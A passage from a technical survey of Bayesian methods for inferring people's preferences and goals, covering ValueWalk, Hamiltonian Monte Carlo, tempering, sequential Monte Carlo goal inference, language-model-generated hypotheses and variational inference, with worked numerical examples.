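$$p_Q(Q)=p_R\big((I-\gamma\bar P)Q\big)\,\det(I-\gamma\bar P).$$

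The determinant measures how much the conversion from Q-values to rewards shrinks or stretches a small region. In a world with one state and one action that leads back to it, *R* = 0.1*Q*, so the determinant is 0.1. A prior with a standard deviation of 1 over rewards has a standard deviation of 10 over Q-values, and its density is a tenth as high.

The determinant changes only when the best policy changes, so a program can store it between steps of the chain. Bajgar and colleagues also report that leaving it out made no significant difference to their samples, but it would matter in some problems. Suppose a person can either stay in one place, collecting a reward at every time step, or leave for good. The determinant is 0.1 if staying is best and 1 if leaving is best, so omitting it would multiply the odds that staying is best by ten.

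ValueWalk also has trouble with rewards that have only a few parameters. If three weights determine the reward in all 100 states, the possible Q-values lie on a three-dimensional surface inside a space with at least 100 dimensions, and ordinary proposals would nearly always miss it. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a system that chooses which demonstrations to request. The system used PolicyWalk for an environment with structured rewards and the faster ValueWalk for one where each state had its own random reward. It reran its chain from scratch at every step of active learning because each new demonstration changes the posterior.

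### Hamiltonian Monte Carlo

A random proposal in a high-dimensional space usually makes the candidate worse, because it has to get many quantities right at once. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) uses the slope of the log-posterior to find distant candidates that are still probable. It simulates a ball rolling without friction over a landscape whose height is the negative log-posterior, so probable candidates lie in the valleys. The ball starts at the current candidate with a random push, and its final position becomes the proposal.

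For the tea-drinker, a ball that starts at *u* = 0 with a push of 1 to the right rolls down through the valley and up the other side to about 1.77 before turning back. With an exact simulation, HMC would accept any stopping point, because the ball's total energy stays constant. The computer simulates the motion in small steps, and an acceptance test corrects for the resulting errors. The plain Metropolis algorithm would accept a jump from 0 to 1.77 about 61% of the time. The difference is modest in one dimension but becomes much larger with more dimensions.

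Bajgar and colleagues use a version of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) called the no-U-turn sampler, which stops each simulated trajectory when it starts to double back. HMC needs the gradient of the log posterior at every step of the simulation, and computing it through a planning algorithm is awkward. ValueWalk avoids this because its posterior is a short formula in the Q-values. The maximum in the Bellman equation has a kink where two actions tie, so Bajgar and colleagues replace it with a smooth approximation.

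They also built a version of PolicyWalk that uses HMC, to separate the benefit of HMC from the benefit of sampling Q-values. The table shows how many seconds each method took per effective sample. An effective sample is a stretch of the chain that carries as much information as one independent sample.

| Method | Gridworld with 9 states | Gridworld with 36 states | Gridworld with 144 states |
|---|---|---|---|
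| PolicyWalk | 0.86 | 9.00 | 246.43 |
| PolicyWalk with HMC | 0.80 | 4.18 | 18.44 |
| ValueWalk | 0.20 | 0.71 | 0.77 |

With 144 states, ValueWalk was 320 times as fast as PolicyWalk. HMC accounts for a factor of 13 and sampling Q-values for a factor of 24. A thousand effective samples would take PolicyWalk almost three days and ValueWalk 13 minutes. ValueWalk's time barely rose between 36 and 144 states, but three small grids are too few to establish how its time grows with the number of states.

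On the smallest grid, Bajgar and colleagues found no significant difference between the two methods' samples for any of the nine rewards. They compared each reward separately, so they didn't test whether the methods agreed on the relationships between rewards, which carry much of the information. In this grid, the demonstrator heads for a corner where the episode ends, either because the corner has a positive reward or because the other squares have negative rewards and the corner is a way out. The samples represent both explanations, since the corner's reward is negative only in samples where the other rewards are negative too. Treating the nine rewards as independent would lose this link.

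Bajgar and colleagues also compared ValueWalk with AVRIL, a faster method that fits a normal distribution to each reward. In the small gridworld, AVRIL's distributions were so narrow that they made the true rewards of both the goal and an obstacle extremely improbable. This was partly because AVRIL, unlike ValueWalk, had no model of the environment. When the researchers gave it one, it could learn about the obstacle, which the demonstrator had never visited. But AVRIL's reward distributions are still too narrow, because it keeps only a single estimate of the Q-values.

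They then tested both methods on three standard control tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, swinging up a double pendulum and landing a simulated spacecraft. Both methods came close to the expert's performance with 15 demonstrations, though ValueWalk needed fewer. With little data on the landing task, AVRIL assigned the expert's actions an average log-probability of about −10, or 1 in 20,000, even though there were only four possible actions. ValueWalk took 2 to 19 hours, while AVRIL took 1 to 5 minutes.

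The control tasks have continuous states, so ValueWalk samples the parameters of a small neural network that outputs Q-values. It approximates the average over next states with the single next state in the data and drops the determinant. The claim that ValueWalk samples from the true posterior is therefore much stronger for the gridworlds than for the control tasks.

Researchers now use ValueWalk as a reference for faster methods in small environments. In their 2026 work on the variational method QVIRL, Bajgar and colleagues drew 5,000 ValueWalk samples for each of 100 random 64-state gridworlds and measured how closely the faster methods matched them. The true reward fell inside ValueWalk's 90% intervals 88.8% of the time, so the reference seems sound. Planning with ValueWalk's average reward function scored 75 on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best possible policy scores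 100. Better sampling could do little to close the remaining gap, which comes mostly from a lack of data, as the demonstrations covered at most 25 states in each world.

### When a chain avoids the exponential cost

The mixing time of a chain is the number of steps it needs before its position has almost the right distribution, wherever it started. A chain is faster than enumeration if its mixing time grows only polynomially with the number of weights.

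The best-understood case is a log-concave posterior, meaning one whose logarithm curves downwards everywhere, like a dome. Such a posterior has a single peak, and a chain can climb towards it from any starting point without first having to go down. The tea-drinker's posterior is log-concave. So is the posterior of the flat-hunter from the section on costs, who has 20 weights and chose between pairs of flats. For a one-step Boltzmann choice with option features $x_o$ and weights *w*,

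$$\ln P(o\mid w)=\beta\,w\cdot x_o-\ln\sum_{o'}e^{\beta\,w\cdot x_{o'}}.$$

The first term is linear in *w*, and the second is the negative of a function that curves upwards. Their sum, and the total over any number of choices, can therefore only be flat or curve downwards. A Gaussian prior adds more downward curvature. If β is also unknown, this guarantee no longer applies, because β multiplies the weights.

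Ramachandran and Amir quote a theorem of Applegate and Kannan that gives a bound on the mixing time. Suppose there are *n* weights between −*d* and *d*, the log-posterior changes by at most *a* when every weight changes by at most 1, and it dips at most *b* below a straight line drawn between any two of its points. A chain on a fine enough grid then mixes to within an error ε in a number of steps of order

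$$n^2d^2a^2e^{2b}\ln\frac{1}{\varepsilon}.$$

For a log-concave posterior, *b* is zero. For the flat-hunter, *n* is 20, *d* = 5 covers almost all of the prior, and *a* is roughly 1,200 with 50 choices. Apart from the logarithm and a constant factor, the bound is about 10^10 steps, compared with 10^20 rows in the table of candidates. Real chains usually need far fewer steps than such bounds suggest, so the bound's growth is more informative than its value. Doubling the number of weights to 40 multiplies the bound by 16, while the table grows to 10^40 rows.

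Planning breaks log-concavity because an optimal Q-value is a maximum over policies. Each policy's value is a straight line in the rewards, and the maximum of several lines curves upwards where one overtakes another. Ramachandran and Amir's rapid-mixing theorem for PolicyWalk limits the damage by keeping the rewards small. With *N* states, a uniform prior and rewards between $-R_{\max}$ and $R_{\max}$, they show that

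$$b\le\frac{2\beta N R_{\max}}{1-\gamma}.$$

If $R_{\max}$ shrinks in proportion to 1/*N*, then *b* stays constant and the chain mixes in a number of steps of order $N^2\ln(1/\varepsilon)$.

This condition is more restrictive than it looks. With 1,000 states, $R_{\max}$ = 0.001, a discount rate of 0.9 and β = 1, no two Q-values differ by more than 0.02, so a simulated person picks the better of two actions at most 50.5% of the time. The constant is also enormous, since *b* is 20 and $e^{2b}$ is about 2 × 10^17.

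Scaling up the rewards changes the likelihood, which depends on β times the rewards. It doesn't change the optimal policy, which is why Ramachandran and Amir argue that requiring small rewards is no real restriction. Allowing someone to pick the better action up to 88% of the time would require a β of 100, which raises *b* to 2,000 and makes the bound useless. The theorem's conditions also keep the posterior within a fixed factor of the prior, however many states there are, so weighted draws from the prior would also avoid exponential growth under those conditions.

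The proof also simplifies the Boltzmann formula by treating its denominator as a constant, although the denominator changes with the rewards. This is a less serious problem than the restriction on rewards, because a similar argument works with the denominator restored and larger constants.

### Separated peaks

Suppose someone's utilities for tea and coffee each lie between 0 and 1, with a uniform prior, and β is 5. Every morning, the person visits a café, where they can have one drink, instead of staying at home, which has a known utility of 0.8. The visit is worth the larger of the two drinks' utilities, but the observer never sees which drink they have. Every afternoon, they choose a cake with a known utility of 1.2 over a tray with both drinks. The tray is worth the sum of the drinks' utilities.

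| Tea, coffee | Chance of picking the café | Chance of picking the cake | Likelihood of one day | Likelihood of 20 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0 | 0.731 | 0.731 | 0.534 | 3.6 × 10^−6 |
| 0, 1 | 0.731 | 0.731 | 0.534 | 3.6 × 10^−6 |
| 0.55, 0.55 | 0.223 | 0.622 | 0.139 | 6.9 × 10^−18 |

The person likes one drink and doesn't care for the other, and each drink is equally likely to be the one they like. A chain that moves in small steps can only get from one possibility to the other through a point where the two utilities are equal. The last row shows roughly the most probable such point. After 20 days, that point is about 5 × 10^11 times less probable than either peak, so crossing would take hundreds of billions of steps. Each additional day multiplies the number of steps by almost 4. HMC doesn't solve the problem, because its usual momentum is too small to carry it through a region of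 such low probability.

A chain that starts near "likes tea" would therefore suggest that the person certainly likes tea, when the correct probability is a half. Its samples would look stable. Starting several chains in different places would probably reveal both peaks, but not how probable each one is, because the fraction of chains that end up at a peak depends on where they started, while the peak's posterior probability depends on its height and width.

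If someone knows how the peaks are related, they can add a proposal that jumps between them, which here would swap the two utilities. Some peaks are equivalent, so a chain needs to visit only one of them. For example, the neural network that ValueWalk used for the pole-balancing task has 8 hidden units, and reordering them gives 40,320 versions of the network with the same Q-values.

*Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling* (Katupilla and Lakshminath, 2026) reports what may be a milder case. Its sampler receives 20 demonstrations from two kinds of simulated people, some who prefer red objects and others who prefer blue ones, and must infer how many kinds there are, who belongs to which, and each kind's reward weights. After 300 sweeps through the data, the chain had three groups that only partly matched the true ones, scoring 0.46 on a scale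 where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. In the main experiment, which used the same settings but 500 sweeps, it found the two groups perfectly.

Katupilla and Lakshminath conclude that the chain needed the extra sweeps to escape an intermediate peak. But the main run had already settled on two groups by about sweep 250, so luck may explain some of the difference. They propose adding moves that split or merge whole groups.

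They also divided the demonstrations among several processors to save time. Eight processors made the sampler almost five times as fast, but the score fell from 0.80 with one processor to 0.14 with eight. After each sweep, the program treated two processors' groups as the same only if their weights agreed to within a millionth. Each processor had changed its weights independently, so the program often counted the same group twice.

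### Tempering

Tempering raises the likelihood to the power 1/*T*, where *T* is a temperature above 1. This lowers the posterior's peaks relative to its valleys, making it easier for a chain to cross between peaks. In the café example with *T* = 10, the peaks are only about 15 times as probable as the best crossing point, so a chain crosses often.

The flattened distribution is the wrong one to sample from, so parallel tempering runs several chains at different temperatures and sometimes proposes that two of them swap candidates. The chains accept a swap with probability

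$$\min\left(1,\;e^{(1/T_1-1/T_2)(\ell_2-\ell_1)}\right),$$

where $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ are the log-likelihoods of their current candidates. Suppose the chain at *T* = 1 has a log-likelihood of −12.5 and the chain at *T* = 2 has one of −14. They then swap with probability $e^{-0.75}$, or 0.47. The hot chains find new peaks, and the swaps pass them down to the coldest chain, which still samples from the exact posterior.

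The temperatures have to be close together or the chains will rarely swap, and problems with more dimensions need more temperatures. *Bayesian learning of the optimal action-value function in a Markov decision process* (2025) also uses intermediate distributions to deal with a difficult posterior over Q-values, and combines MCMC with sequential Monte Carlo.

Tempering can fail when the peaks have different widths. Suppose a posterior over 20 weights has two peaks with equal probability, but one is ten times narrower in every direction and therefore 10^20 times as high. With a flat prior, the narrow peak has only about one ten-billionth of the probability at *T* = 2. The hot chains would almost never visit it and so could not pass it to the colder chains, and finding it could still take exponentially long.

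## Tracking goals with weighted samples and proposed candidates

A Markov chain samples from one fixed posterior, so it has to be run again after each new observation. This is awkward for an assistant that watches someone cook and sees a new action every few seconds. Sequential Monte Carlo (SMC) keeps a population of weighted hypotheses and updates all of them whenever the person acts. Most work in this area is on inferring goals. A goal is a simple utility function that equals 1 if the person reaches a certain outcome and 0 otherwise.

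### One round of updating

Suppose someone walks into a kitchen wanting tea, coffee, soup or toast. An assistant starts with one hypothesis for each, all with a weight of 0.25. A round of SMC has four steps:

1. Propose what comes next under each hypothesis, such as the person's next action.
2. Multiply each weight by the probability of what the person actually did, then rescale the weights to add up to 1. Suppose the person fills the kettle, which has a probability of 0.7 under "tea" and 0.1 under each of the others. The weights become 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1.
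3. If the weights have become too uneven, draw a new population of the same size from the old one. Each draw picks a hypothesis with probability equal to its weight, and all the new weights are equal.
4. Refresh the population by making random changes to the hypotheses.

The usual measure of unevenness is the effective sample size,

$$\mathrm{ESS}=\frac{1}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

Four equal weights give an effective sample size of 4. The kitchen weights give 1/(0.49 + 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.01) = 1.9, about the same as two equally weighted hypotheses. If the assistant resamples whenever the effective sample size falls below half the population size, it resamples at this step because 1.9 is less than 2.

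Resampling saves computation because the assistant stops simulating unlikely hypotheses, but it can also remove the correct one. With four draws, "soup" disappears with probability 0.9^4, or 66%. Suppose it does, and the person then takes out a stock cube, which has a probability of 0.9 under "soup" and 0.01 under the others. The correct posterior for "soup" is now 0.91, but the assistant's estimate stays at zero whatever the person does next, because reweighting only affects hypotheses that are still in the population. The effective sample size doesn't reveal the problem. If all four survivors are copies of "tea", their weights are equal and the effective sample size is 4, its maximum.

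A refresh move can bring soup back. The standard choice is a Metropolis-Hastings step, as in the previous section, applied to each hypothesis separately. If the step proposes changing "tea" to "soup", the assistant compares how probable the person's actions so far are under each goal. The kettle and the stock cube have a probability of 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 under soup and 0.7 × 0.01 = 0.007 under tea, so the assistant accepts the change. But the assistant has to score each proposed change on the person's whole history, so refreshing after every action takes time proportional to the square of the number of actions, unless the program can reuse earlier calculations.

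SMC needs refresh moves when a utility function has many continuous weights. A person's utility function stays the same from one action to the next, so without refreshing, the population contains only copies of the first draws from the prior. One of those draws would already have to be close to the right answer, which is the same search problem that made importance sampling exponential. With refreshing, SMC works like tempering. Each action usually moves the posterior only a short distance, so a modest population can follow it. A very surprising action, such as the stock cube, moves the posterior a long way, and resampling may discard most of the population.

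### Planning only as far as the person has acted

With Boltzmann choice, the observer has to solve a planning problem for every goal in advance. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) avoids this by assuming that the person doesn't plan everything in advance. Much of the later work builds on its algorithm, Sequential Inverse Plan Search (SIPS).

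The simulated person has a random search budget, which averages 38 states in the main experiments. They look for a route with a noisy version of A*, a search algorithm that ranks each state by the cost of reaching it plus an estimate of the remaining cost to the goal. The noisy version explores a state whose total is *f* with probability proportional to $e^{-f/\gamma}$. With γ = 0.1, as in the experiments, a state whose total is one step longer is about 22,000 times less likely to be explored next, so most of the person's mistakes come from the small budget. When the budget runs out, the person follows the partial plan to the last state the search selected and plans again from there. They also replan if something unexpected happens.

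Each hypothesis in SIPS contains a goal and a partial plan. When a new observation arrives, SIPS runs the planner only for hypotheses whose plans have run out or no longer fit their predicted state. It then weights each hypothesis by how closely its predicted state matches the observed one. The observation model gives positions a normal error with a standard deviation of a quarter of a square, so a predicted position that is one square off reduces a hypothesis's weight by a factor of about 3,000 relative to an exact match.

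Because the penalties are so steep, SIPS has two kinds of refresh move. One proposes a different goal, favouring goals close to the person's current state. The other estimates where a hypothesised plan diverged from the person's actual behaviour and replans from that point.

This model of the person can explain plans that fail. In one test, an agent in a maze has to open two doors to reach a blue gem, and each key works only once. The agent uses its only key on the first door without collecting the others it needs, so it can never reach the gem. SIPS correctly infers that the agent wanted the blue gem, since an agent that plans only a short way ahead could easily make this mistake. Bayesian IRL with Boltzmann choice favours a red gem, and its probabilities stop changing after the mistake because no goal is reachable any more.

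Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared SIPS with two versions of Bayesian IRL in four domains: a taxi that has to deliver a passenger, a maze with three gems, blocks that spell one of five words, and an intruder who attacks up to ten computer servers. The last column of the table shows results for a version of Bayesian IRL that received the test routes in advance and concentrated its planning on the states they visit. Each cell gives the share of tests in which the method ranked the true goal first, after a quarter and after three quarters of the actions.

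| Domain | Goals | States | SIPS | Bayesian IRL | Bayesian IRL with the routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | 3 | 125 | 53%, 67% | 33%, 92% | 42%, 86% |
| Maze | 3 | about 10^5 | 74%, 74% | 33%, 33% | 44%, 80% |
| Block words | 5 | about 10^5 | 78%, 91% | 42%, 56% | 73%, 96% |
| Intrusion | 20 | about 10^30 | 65%, 87% | 5%, 5% | 94%, 100% |

In the three larger domains, SIPS took an average of 0.9 to 28 seconds per action, while ordinary Bayesian IRL took 64 to 1,069. The two methods ran on different computers and in different programming languages, but SIPS also explored far fewer states. In the maze, for example, it explored 2,099, compared with 250,000 for Bayesian IRL.

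The accuracy figures are less favourable to SIPS than they look. Ordinary Bayesian IRL did badly mainly because its planner hadn't finished, and it ended up more accurate than SIPS when the planner could finish, as in the taxi domain, or was told where to plan. The suboptimal test routes also came from the same model of the person that SIPS assumes. On routes from five human volunteers, SIPS ranked the true goal first 79% of the time in the maze and 73% with the blocks, which suggests SIPS doesn't depend too heavily on that assumption.

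In a separate comparison, eight people inferred the goals behind ten routes in the maze. Their average judgements had a correlation of 0.89 with the inferences from SIPS and 0.51 with those from Bayesian IRL. The two methods differed, for example, when the agent turned back to fetch a key it had missed. SIPS treats this as a new plan, while the Boltzmann choice model in Bayesian IRL treats it as a series of random slips.

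The runs in the table used ten hypotheses for every possible goal, which comes to only 200 hypotheses for the maximum of 20 goals. They did not use refresh moves, which are hard to tune and require more planning. SIPS makes each candidate much quicker to evaluate, but in this form it still needs a complete list of candidates.

### Goals that nobody can list

In *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples*, Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues (2024) removed the list of possible goals. Their observer watches someone stack lettered blocks and has to guess the word, which can be any English word of three to eight letters that the blocks can spell. The blocks in each test allowed between 145 and 807 words. People think of words that the stacked letters suggest, such as "pink" when they see "ink", rather than going through every possible word.

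The model imitates this with a bottom-up proposal. After each move, it picks a partial word from the blocks on the table, usually the one the person has just added to, and completes it using statistics on which letters tend to follow which. The time this takes hardly depends on how many words exist. The model then checks each proposed word from the top down, by simulating a person who wanted to spell it from the start. The weight of a new word *g* is

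$$w=\frac{P(g)\,P(\text{actions so far}\mid g)}{Q(g\mid\text{latest move})},$$

where *Q* is the probability of proposing it.

Dividing by *Q* stops words from gaining probability just because they are proposed often. Suppose "pink" has a prior of 0.02 and "drink" a prior of 0.01, and both explain the moves equally well. If the proposal generates "pink" 40% of the time and "drink" 5% of the time, "pink" would have far too much weight in the population without this correction. With it, each copy of "drink" gets four times the weight of a copy of "pink", but "pink" turns up eight times as often, so the total weights are 2 to 1, matching the priors.

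The top-down check also removes words that fit the letters but not the actions. If the person now puts a T on top of the P, "pink" is still a good completion of "ink". But someone who wanted to spell "pink" wouldn't have covered the P, so the weight on "pink" drops sharply.

The table compares this method with exact inference over all the words and with proposals that are never checked against the model. This method and exact inference use the same fast planner.

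| Method | Seconds per action | Average probability of the true word | Standard deviation between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact inference | 7.31 | 0.153 | 0 |
| Proposals with weighting, 2 hypotheses | 0.08 | 0.177 | 0.218 |
| Proposals with weighting, 10 hypotheses | 0.26 | 0.178 | 0.095 |
| Proposals with weighting, 50 hypotheses | 0.95 | 0.178 | 0.049 |
| Proposals alone, 10 hypotheses | 0.0008 | 0.139 | 0.073 |

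With ten hypotheses, the method is 28 times as fast as exact inference. It also gives the true word a higher probability, but this isn't evidence of a better approximation. Exact inference computes the posterior that the model implies, so a method that had converged to it would also give the true word an average probability of 0.153. The average is still 0.178 with 50 hypotheses, so some error remains, and it happens to favour the true words in these tests. With two hypotheses, the results vary too much between runs for a single run to be reliable.

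The method with two hypotheses also matched 100 human players most closely, although the players still agreed with one another more than with any model. The research was partly about how people make such guesses, and the model's errors can be a strength for that purpose, but they would be a flaw in an assistant.

### What a good proposal can miss

A good proposal reduces the number of samples needed because it is closer to the posterior than the prior is. Suppose 800 words are equally probable under the prior, and the person's moves rule out all but one. The prior is then 6.7 nats from the posterior, and finding the word takes about 800 draws. If the proposal suggests the word one time in five, the distance is 1.6 nats and finding the word takes about five draws.

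Tracking only a few hypotheses can also miss the right word. In one test, the word was "chump" and the early moves suggested "jump" and "hump". Exact inference gave "chump" a substantial probability by the tenth move. The version with two hypotheses mostly missed it until the twelfth and last move, as did most of the human players. If the proposal suggested "chump" one time in 1,000, two proposals after each of 12 moves would have about a 2% chance of finding it. If the proposal never suggested it, more samples wouldn't help, and the output wouldn't show that a word was missing.

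Drawing some candidates from the prior limits the damage from a poor proposal. If one candidate in ten comes from the prior, the combined proposal gives every word at least a tenth of its prior probability. The target's distance from the combined proposal is then at most ln 10, or about 2.3 nats, greater than its distance from the prior. This helps less when the prior is so broad that a random draw from it is almost never sensible.

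The correction also requires the probability of each proposal, which may be difficult to calculate. In the word game, the proposal picks a tower of blocks at random before completing it, and several towers can lead to the same word. The program can calculate the probability of the word given the tower it picked, but the correction requires the average of this probability over all towers.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues use the known probability in place of the average. This can be right on average, because the formula divides by the probability. Suppose towers A and B are equally likely and lead to the proposal "song" with probabilities 0.4 and 0.1. The average probability is 0.25, so the correct multiplier is 1/0.25 = 4. When the proposal is "song", it came from A 80% of the time, which gives a multiplier of 2.5, and from B 20% of the time, which gives 10. The average multiplier is therefore 0.8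 × 2.5 + 0.2 × 10 = 4.

The trick makes individual weights noisier, and it works only if every tower has some chance of leading to the word. If B could never lead to "song", the overall probability would be 0.2 and the correct multiplier would be 5, but the program would always use 2.5. A proposal that can only complete the tower it picked may well break this condition, and drawing more samples would not correct the weights.

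Language models raise the same difficulty. A program can often get the probability of an exact piece of text, but the probability of proposing a goal is the sum over all its wordings, such as "make tea" and "brew a cup of tea". If the model reasons before answering, the probability of the answer is an average over every line of reasoning that could have led to it.

### Candidates written by language models

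A language model can suggest almost any goal that people write about, whereas letter statistics can only suggest words. It can also write candidates as programs. *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (Zandonati, Lozano-Pérez and Kaelbling, 2025) uses this to teach a robot arm from one to three demonstrations. From a demonstration, a model that handles both images and text proposes Python programs that might describe what the person intended. Each program takes a description of a scene and returns a list of goals, their order and any constraints, such as "put the utensils in the pot upright, in size order". The same program produces a different plan in a new kitchen.

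Programs that fit a demonstration are easy to write, so they have to be compared using the prior and the likelihood. Suppose a person puts three utensils in a pot from smallest to largest. There are six possible orders, so the demonstration has a probability of 1/6 if the person doesn't care about order and 1 if they want size order. After three such demonstrations, the likelihood ratio is 216 to 1 in favour of size order. But a program that specifies the exact position of every utensil fits even better, and only a prior that favours sensible intentions counts against it.

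Computing the likelihood exactly would require solving many long planning problems for each program, so Zandonati and colleagues use a faster approximate score. It is based on how rational the person's strategy would have been, whether the robot could carry it out, and how specifically the program predicts what happened. They then give the scores to the language model, which writes better candidates, and repeat the cycle. Success rates were 34 percentage points higher with one demonstration and 28 points higher with three than for methods in which the same kind of model plans without this inference.

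The posterior covers only the programs the language model has written, each of which describes an intention. These programs are richer than a single goal, but they aren't utility functions. A program can specify that the utensils should be upright and in size order, but not which requirement the person would give up if the pot were too small to meet both. The robot carries out only the best program, so its remaining uncertainty doesn't affect what it does.

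### Programs that predict behaviour without explaining it

*Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (Jha, Huang and colleagues, 2025) models behaviour as programs, without representing intentions. Its system, ROTE, uses a language model to write about 30 Python programs that could have produced the observed behaviour, such as "walk left until you reach a wall, then walk right". Each program predicts one action at a time. The likelihood gives that action a probability of 1 − ε and splits the remaining ε among the other actions. ROTE replaces programs that predict almost nothing correctly, then combines the predictions of the rest according to their weights.

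Scoring a program only requires running it, not solving a planning problem, unless the program contains a planner. Once ROTE has its programs, it can predict many steps ahead very quickly. The table shows ROTE's best results using a small language model and the best results from asking such a model directly for the next action. The first two rows are averages over the next ten actions in a small grid world. The last row is for a single action, a simulated household robot's choice of tool.

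| Behaviour to predict | ROTE | Asking a language model directly |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated agents that follow fixed scripts | 52% | 34% |
| People playing in the same grid world | 33% | 18% |
| A household robot that a language model controls | 54% | 33% |

ROTE predicted human players about as accurately as other people did. It did better on some repetitive routines, while people did better on tasks with a clear purpose, such as moving all the pink blocks to a corner. Its programs also transferred to new grids without further inference, though with lower accuracy.

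Replacing poor programs improved early predictions when ROTE had few candidates, but the advantage shrank as the initial number of candidates grew. Jha and colleagues suggest that the language model's first set of programs is often already varied enough. Program length wasn't part of the likelihood, but the conditions that produced shorter programs also tended to give better predictions.

ROTE's probabilities are harder to trust than its predictions. As a program's prior, ROTE uses the probability that the language model assigns to the program's text when the record of behaviour is in the prompt. It then multiplies this prior by the likelihood of the same record, which counts the evidence twice. Suppose two programs are equally plausible beforehand and the person's actions are four times as probable under the first. The first program's posterior should be 0.80. If the prior already reflects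 the actions and favours the first program by 4 to 1, multiplying by the likelihood again gives 16 to 1, or 0.94. This may not change which action ROTE predicts, but it would matter to an assistant that uses the posterior to decide whether to ask a question. Scoring the program's text without the record in the prompt would avoid the problem.

The posterior is over behaviour programs, which predict what a person does without representing what the person wants. In the garage example from the first section, the program "walks past the garage every Saturday without opening it" fits both an owner who treasures the boxes inside and one who hasn't found time to throw them away. It may predict both owners perfectly, but an agent can't use it to decide whether to clear the garage. Likewise, a program that predicts someone giving in to temptation includes the temptation but doesn't represent the person's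 preferences separately. Jha and colleagues acknowledge that their work covers only predicting actions.

AutoToM, another 2025 system, keeps goals in the model. Its language model proposes hypotheses about a person's beliefs, goals and desires, and Bayesian inverse planning weighs them, so the posterior is over mental states. In Jha and colleagues' tests, its best scores were 20% for scripted agents, 16% for people and 5% for the household robot. With two of the three language models, it scored zero in every test. Random guessing among the grid world's six actions would score about 17%, so AutoToM probably failed to produce usable answers, and the comparison is weak evidence about its approach to inference.

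### Letting a language model write the world as well

Inverse planning also needs a model of the environment, which researchers have usually written by hand for each task. *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to write it. The system, LIRAS, reads a description of a situation and produces formal rules for the environment and a list of what the person might want or believe. It then converts a series of images into states and actions, one grid square at a time. An extended version of SIPS does the inference.

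The rules can change which goal a person's behaviour suggests. In one maze with four gems, the player walks up and turns right towards a blue key. If each key opens only one door, gem B is the most probable goal, because a player who wanted any of the others would have gone for a closer key. If keys work more than once, the blue key also gives access to gem A, and gems A and B become almost equally probable. LIRAS and the human participants both made this adjustment.

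The posterior covers whatever the question asks about, which in the mazes is goals. In another task, an astronaut crosses several kinds of terrain and picks up packages on the way, and LIRAS infers the value of each package and the penalty for crossing each terrain. Together these make up a small utility function, so this task is the closest these systems come to a posterior over utility functions. The table gives correlations with human judgements. The last column gives results for a version in which a language model replaces the inference engine, reading the same formal rules and answering directly.

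| Task | LIRAS | OpenAI's o3 | LIRAS without the inference engine |
|---|---|---|---|
| A student's beliefs about food trucks | 0.80 | 0.52 | 0.03 |
| The student's preferences among them | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.19 |
| The astronaut's value for packages | 0.87 | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| The astronaut's cost of terrain | 0.75 | 0.80 | −0.08 |
| Goals in five kinds of maze | 0.74 to 0.79 | 0.52 to 0.81 | −0.11 to 0.57 |

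LIRAS and the version without the engine use the same small language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, so the difference between them is good evidence that explicit inference helped that model. The comparison with o3 is weaker evidence because o3 already matched LIRAS on some tasks, and much stronger models have appeared since. All the scores measure agreement with human onlookers. The astronaut, like the walker in Evans and colleagues' experiments, has no real preferences to recover.

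LIRAS also uses only one written model for each situation. Ying and colleagues found little variation among the models that ran successfully, because the instructions stated the rules in full. In an ordinary kitchen nobody states the rules, so the language model would have to infer some of them. In the maze, if it inferred that keys work only once, LIRAS would favour gem B without accounting for the chance that this rule was wrong. Running the inference under several written models, weighted by how well they explain the observations, would include that uncertainty in the posterior, but each extra model would require planning for every candidate again.

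## Fitting an approximate posterior at scale

Variational inference represents the posterior with a formula, rather than with a collection of candidates as Markov chains and particle populations do. It starts from a family of convenient distributions, such as the normal distributions, and searches for the member closest to the posterior. This search is an optimisation problem, so it can use the gradient methods that train neural networks, which makes it practical for large data sets and for inputs such as images. However, even the closest member may approximate the posterior poorly.

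### The evidence lower bound

Closeness here means the KL divergence of the fitted distribution *q* from the posterior. Nobody can compute it directly, because the posterior contains P(D), the probability of the observed choices averaged over every candidate. Rearranging Bayes' theorem gets round this:

$$\ln P(D)=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_q[\ln P(D\mid U)]-\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,P(U))}_{\text{evidence lower bound}}+\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,P(U\mid D)).$$

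The left-hand side doesn't depend on *q*, so raising the evidence lower bound reduces the last divergence by the same amount. The bound has two terms, neither of which requires P(D). The first is high when *q* gives high probability to candidates that explain the choices well, and the second penalises *q* for moving away from the prior.

For the tea-drinker in the section on Markov chains, who picked tea twice, ln P(D) is −1.23. If *q* is the prior, the bound is −1.61. A normal distribution with a mean of 0.70 and a standard deviation of 0.85 raises the bound to −1.23, so the fit is almost perfect.

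The fit is much worse when the posterior has two peaks. Suppose someone strongly prefers either tea or coffee, but we can't tell which from the evidence. The posterior over the utility of tea minus the utility of coffee then has equal peaks at +1 and −1, each with a standard deviation of 0.1. The table compares two normal approximations to this posterior.

| Normal distribution | KL divergence of the fit from the posterior | KL divergence of the posterior from the fit |
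|---|---|---|
| One peak (mean 1, standard deviation 0.1) | 0.69 | 99.3 |
| Both peaks (mean 0, standard deviation 1) | 18.1 | 1.6 |

Variational inference minimises the first of these divergences, so it fits a single peak. The wide distribution scores badly because it gives a lot of probability to the region around zero, where the posterior has almost none. Missing half of the posterior adds only ln 2, or 0.69 nats, to the divergence. The fitted distribution would therefore imply near certainty about which drink the person prefers, when the correct probability is a half, and the starting point of the search would determine which drink. Minimising the other divergence would cover both peaks, but it requires averages over the posterior, which the method is meant to estimate.

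Variational inference can also understate uncertainty when there is only one peak. The flat-hunter's weights on daylight and money, for example, are correlated under the posterior. If each has a standard deviation of 1 and the correlation is 0.95, the best fit that treats them as independent gives each a standard deviation of 0.31, because a wider distribution would include combinations that are very improbable under the posterior.

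### AVRIL and its single Q-function

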